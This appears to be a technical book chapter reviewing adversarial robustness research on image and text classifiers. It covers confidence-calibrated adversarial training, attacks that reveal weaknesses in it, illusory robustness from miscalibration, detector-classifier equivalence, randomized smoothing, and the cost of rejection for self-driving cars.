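Training for lower confidence is meant to influence a network's predictions on images changed by more than the training limit. Standard adversarial training teaches the network to give the right answer confidently for every change within that limit. Stutz and colleagues suspect that this pattern cannot extend sensibly to more distant images, which would explain why attackers often find errors just beyond the limit. Predictions that give every class equal probability can extend in all directions without contradiction. A network that has learned to make them for small changes to every pixel might therefore also be unsure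 about larger changes, or about drastic changes to a few pixels.

The softer targets can also protect accuracy on clean images. Stutz and colleagues consider a data set with only two distinct images, of different classes, that lie exactly one limit apart, with copies of the first making up 70 percent of the data. Standard adversarial training assigns both labels to the space between the images. Stutz and colleagues prove that the network that minimizes its loss gives both images the more common label, an error rate of 30 percent. The network that minimizes the CCAT loss makes no errors, because the target at the full limit is uniform and does not conflict with the other image's label.

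### What CCAT gained and lost

Stutz and colleagues tested the method on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10. They set each threshold so that the network accepted 99 percent of the clean held-out images it classified correctly. The table shows errors on clean images without rejection, and robust errors under an attack that maximizes confidence in a wrong answer.

| Images and training | Error, clean | Robust error, no rejection | Robust error, with rejection |
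|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ordinary | 3.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| House numbers, standard adversarial | 3.4% | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| House numbers, CCAT | 2.9% | 91.0% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.3% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 16.6% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 10.1% | 95.0% | 63.0% |

Without rejection, CCAT was far worse than standard adversarial training, because teaching the network to be unsure about attacked images left it unable to label most of them correctly. With rejection, CCAT did better on house numbers and about as well on CIFAR-10. It also kept most of the accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images that standard adversarial training lost.

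The larger gains came with attacks that the networks had not met in training. These are robust errors with rejection, counting an image as an error if any of several attacks succeeded:

| Allowed change | House numbers, standard | House numbers, CCAT | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-for limit per colour value | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Twice that limit | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
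| Total length of at most 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Any change to a few pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a three-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

Stutz and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it to raise the network's confidence. The standard networks accepted 86 percent of these images as house numbers and 75 percent as CIFAR-10 objects, while the CCAT networks accepted none. This result is relevant to unfamiliar objects, such as the sofa on the motorway, as well as to attacks, although real objects are much harder than noise to distinguish from training images.

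How robust CCAT looks depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. For house numbers at the trained-for limit, robust error with rejection rose as follows:

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 38.4% | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 steps | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| Worst result from seven attacks with many restarts | 56.0% | 39.1% |

An evaluator who stopped at 200 steps would have reported an error of 5 percent, about an eighth of what the full set of attacks found. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack successfully, but the same numbers could mean that an even better attack would find many more errors.

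### A stronger attack and a price for rejection

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, tested CCAT with attacks they designed to be stronger. They also questioned whether rejecting an altered image should carry no penalty. They point out that a self-driving system that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may be unable to choose a response and may need a person to set the speed.

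Their total robust loss therefore charges for rejections according to the size of the change. In one version, rejecting an altered image costs nothing. In another, rejecting an image counts as a full error if the change was at most 5 percent of the limit. Rejecting an unaltered image is always an error. They compared CCAT with standard adversarial training plus a confidence threshold:

| Images and limit | Standard, free rejection | Standard, small-change rejections count | CCAT, free rejection | CCAT, small-change rejections count |
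|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, trained-for | 8.4% | 8.5% | 16.8% | 92.6% |
| Handwritten digits, larger | 100% | 100% | 24.5% | 99.4% |
| House numbers, trained-for | 53.9% | 53.9% | 54.7% | 100% |
| House numbers, larger | 88.2% | 88.2% | 94.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, trained-for | 50.0% | 50.1% | 72.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 89.5% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 100% |

CCAT had lost its advantage on house numbers and was well behind on CIFAR-10, even when rejection was not penalized. It clearly won only against larger changes to handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues limited how much each colour value could change throughout this comparison, so the comparison does not test CCAT's gains against attacks that change only a few pixels or that limit the total length of the change.

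Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which gave them a reason to attack CCAT hard. That motive matters less here than in most comparisons, because an altered image that produces a confident wrong answer is a real failure, whoever finds it. A more reasonable concern is that they may have trained the CCAT network less well than its inventors did. Part of the higher error also comes from their measure, which counts rejected clean images as errors.

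The columns that count rejections after small changes as failures show a problem that is not due to stronger attacks. On house numbers and CIFAR-10, the attacker could cause either an accepted error or a rejection for every test image. At the trained-for limit, this took a change of at most 0.4 steps on the 0–255 scale, which is finer than an ordinary image file can store. But the loss was also 100 percent at a tenth of the larger limit, or 1.6 steps, which allows changes that a file can store. The model is trained to behave this way, since the training targets reduce the probability of the true class to 0.41 at a tenth of the limit.

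*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) gives another reason for doubt. CCAT's targets set the probability of the true class, but a vehicle does not know the true class, so it has to use the largest probability. When the network misclassifies an image, the largest probability belongs to a different class, and the calibration may not carry over.

### Robustness that comes from a failed search

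Low confidence can also make a network look robust by hindering the attacks used to test it. Many attacks compute the gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the image change the output fastest, and then follow it. If the output barely responds to any change, these attacks have no direction to follow.

Temperature scaling can make a classifier appear more robust without changing any of its answers. When the logits of two classes differ by 4.6, confidence is 0.99, and near that point it changes by about 0.01 for each unit of change in the gap. At a temperature of 0.01, the gap becomes 460 and that rate falls to about 10⁻¹⁹⁸, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. At a temperature of 10,000, confidence is 0.5001 and changes by only 0.000025 per unit, so rounding or noise can hide the effect. In both cases, an altered image that fooled the original network still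 works, but an attack guided by changes in confidence may not find it.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on text classifiers. The main tests used a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, with attacks that replace words or alter characters. The researchers made some networks extremely miscalibrated by changing the temperature. Others unintentionally became almost 100 percent confident because of a step in adversarial training that normalizes the gradients.

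To expose the illusion, the researchers fitted a new temperature on ordinary labelled reviews and attacked the rescaled copy. They then gave the altered reviews to the original network. For the underconfident network, this simple correction was not enough, and they searched for the temperature at which the attack worked best. The table gives accuracy under attack:

| Network | Word attack, before | Word attack, after | Character attack, before | Character attack, after |
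|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.4% | – | 20.1% | – |
| Made overconfident | 59.3% | 20.5% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Made underconfident | 25.2% | 20.9% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Adversarial training that adjusts the update direction | 61.1% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training with normalized gradients | 64.5% | 25.2% | 67.0% | 25.7% |

The apparent threefold gain in robustness nearly vanished. The network that combined adversarial training with the normalizing step kept a lead of about five points over the ordinary one, close to what the same adversarial training achieved without that step. Overconfidence and underconfidence both made networks look more robust than they were, though overconfidence had a much larger effect, so the problem is extreme scores in either direction.

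CCAT may benefit from a similar effect. Stutz and colleagues write that its output is almost flat near the edge of the limit, where an attack would need a direction to follow. That may explain why their own attack needed about 1,000 steps against CCAT, when 200 were enough against standard adversarial training. As a precaution, they included attacks that need no gradients, but Chen and colleagues' higher error rates suggest that they missed some failures.

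A sound evaluation of a low-confidence defence therefore needs several things:

- The evaluator should correct the temperature before attacking and then test the altered inputs on the original network. Raina and colleagues recommend this for every robustness evaluation.
- If the system rejects answers by confidence, the attack should maximize confidence in a wrong answer.
- The tests should include attacks without gradients and many starting points, including the unaltered image. The evaluator should count an image as a failure if any attempt succeeds, and add steps until the error stops rising.
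- The report should give robust error with and without rejection, accuracy on clean images, and the smallest change that forces a rejection.

Raina and colleagues also found a gain in robustness that remained after recalibration. They divided the logits by 200 during training. This brought the class probabilities close together, so the network had to spread its logits further apart to reduce the loss. After recalibration, accuracy rose from 21.4 to 31.5 percent under the word attack and from 21.1 to 35.2 percent under the character attack, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

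Holding down confidence during training improves robustness, at least for these text classifiers. This does not show that a less confident finished network is more robust, because the training produces larger logit gaps, which raise confidence once the training temperature is removed. Raina and colleagues suggest that the larger gaps make the answer harder to change. Gaps alone cannot be the whole explanation, since multiplying all logits by a constant greater than one also widens them without changing any answer. They leave a rigorous account to later work.

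### What a strong rejection claim implies

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the difference in difficulty between rejecting an attacked image and labelling it correctly is smaller than it seems. A detector is robust for an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. One can use such a detector to build a classifier that labels every version within ε/2 correctly, without rejecting any.

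If the detector accepts an altered image, the classifier uses that image's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that one's label instead.

The search always finds an accepted image, because the original image lies within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image, and so at most ε from the original. The detector never accepts a wrong label within ε of the original, so the classifier's answer is right.

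The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. If the classifier mislabels an image at distance ε from the original, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the mislabelled image has a differently labelled neighbour and the detector rejects it. This detector may reject more clean images than the classifier misclassifies, because it rejects those close to a decision boundary.

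Neither search is practical for a neural network, so the theorem does not provide a better defence, but it can be used to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claims made for 12 of them would imply a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector was claimed to have 75 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of length 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75 percent robust accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30 percent.

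A very slow classifier could in principle be more robust than the existing fast ones. Tramèr considers this unlikely because data seem to limit robustness more than computation does. Standard adversarial training can already reach 100 percent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but new images remain difficult. He blames the implausible claims mainly on weak tests, in which the attacker ignored the detector. Some of the detectors had already failed under stronger attacks, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had shown how to bypass ten detection methods.

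CCAT was not among the 14, but the same check applies to it. On CIFAR-10, its robust error with rejection was 52.2 percent for changes of length 2, which implies a classifier with at most about 48 percent robust accuracy at length 1. Tramèr lists the best known accuracy as 66 percent at length 0.85 and 36 percent at length 1.35, which would put it near 57 percent at length 1. The CCAT claim is therefore plausible, but passing the check does not prove it.

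The theorem allows a modest benefit from rejection, and Chen and colleagues describe how to get it. Suppose every clean image is at least three quarters of the limit from the nearest class boundary, and the system rejects any image within a quarter of the limit of that boundary. The system then correctly labels images changed by up to half the limit, and either correctly labels or rejects images changed by more. Their method approximates this by searching near each image and rejecting it if the label changes. On CIFAR-10, at the limit used in training, its total loss was 43.3 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for a confidence threshold. Penalizing rejections of slightly changed images made no difference.

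This method rejects images whose labels are unstable, whatever the confidence. It needs ten search steps for each image, and each step runs the network forwards and backwards. Even if a step took only the 30 milliseconds assumed earlier for a single run, a car at 20 metres per second would travel 6 metres during the search.

Tramèr's proof requires a measure of size under which two small changes combine into a change of limited size. Researchers usually measure a sticker by how many adjoining pixels it covers, and that measure lacks this property. The theorem therefore does not apply to stickers on road signs, which may be the most practical attack on a vehicle.

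### Confidence as a share of votes

In randomized smoothing, which appeared earlier as a way to bound calibration error, high confidence does guarantee robustness. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common label. Confidence is the share of copies with that label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the correct label, no change with a total length below

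$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud around the image, which moves with the image when an attacker shifts it. The votes change fastest if the boundary between classes is flat and perpendicular to the shift. If 99 percent of the cloud lies on the image's side of such a boundary, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's centre, and the attacker has to shift the image that far before the label loses its majority. A boundary of any other shape requires at least as large a shift.

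| Share of votes | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

Temperature scaling cannot inflate confidence measured as a share of votes across noisy copies of the input, because each copy contributes only its label. The share rises only if the network gives the same label to more copies. The guarantee covers only the label's stability, so a wrong label with 99 percent of the votes is as hard to change as a right one.

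The radius is also small in practice. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about 5 of its 255 steps. A sticker that shifted just 100 colour values by half their range would produce a change of length 5, far outside the guarantee.

The engineer has to estimate the true share of votes from a sample of runs. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the share is at least 0.933, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that this bound is wrong. That certifies a radius of 0.75. With 1,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 1.23. As with dropout sampling, running so many copies in sequence would take too long for a moving car.

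Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, used the link between votes and radius to decide how much robustness to demand for each training image. Demanding the same robustness for every image lowers clean accuracy, and they cite an ImageNet network whose clean accuracy fell from 75.8 to 63.9 percent after standard adversarial training.

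The training method classifies several noisy copies of each image and uses the share it gets right as its confidence. When the share is low, it trains mainly on the copies that the network finds easiest. Suppose the network gets two of four copies right. The method then simulates four fair coin tosses and trains on as many of the easiest copies as there are heads, but always at least one. If all four come up heads, it also searches for especially difficult noise close to the copies and trains on the worst case. This image has a 1 in 16 chance of getting that extra step, while an image with every copy right always gets it.

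Jeong and colleagues report that their training method consistently improved certified robustness over earlier methods on five image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It enlarged the certified radius for images the networks classified with high confidence, while limiting the loss of accuracy on those they classified with low confidence. The networks were also more robust to common distortions such as blur.

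The method allows low confidence on difficult images so that training can focus on the images it can make robust. CCAT instead trains the classifier to have low confidence on every attacked image. In a smoothed classifier, lowering the share of votes for the correct class can only shrink the certified radius.

### When an attacker can force a stop

For a vehicle, the value of rejection depends on the loss from the fallback. The earlier example assigned a loss of 1,000 to a crash and 20 to a full stop. If every accepted error causes a crash and every rejection causes a stop, Chen and colleagues' results for larger changes to handwritten digits give an expected loss per attacked image of 1,000 with standard adversarial training. With CCAT, it is 245 from accepted errors plus at most 15 from stops. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to the size used in training, the losses are at most 510 for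 standard training and about 729 for CCAT. Rejection is worthwhile on the digits even though the attacker can stop the vehicle almost at will, but on CIFAR-10 CCAT adds stops without preventing enough errors.

The cost of 20 is based on an isolated stop on an otherwise normal road. An altered sign at a busy junction could stop every car that runs the same network. The San Francisco outage showed how waiting cars can block emergency vehicles.

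An attacker can also stop a car that has no rejection rule, for example by making its network detect a pedestrian who is not there. That usually requires changing the image enough that the network assigns it to one particular class. With CCAT, a much smaller change is enough, because the attacker only has to lower the network's confidence in the right answer. A designer can reduce the damage by making the car slow down and check a laser scanner or a stored map before it stops, since changing the camera image affects neither.
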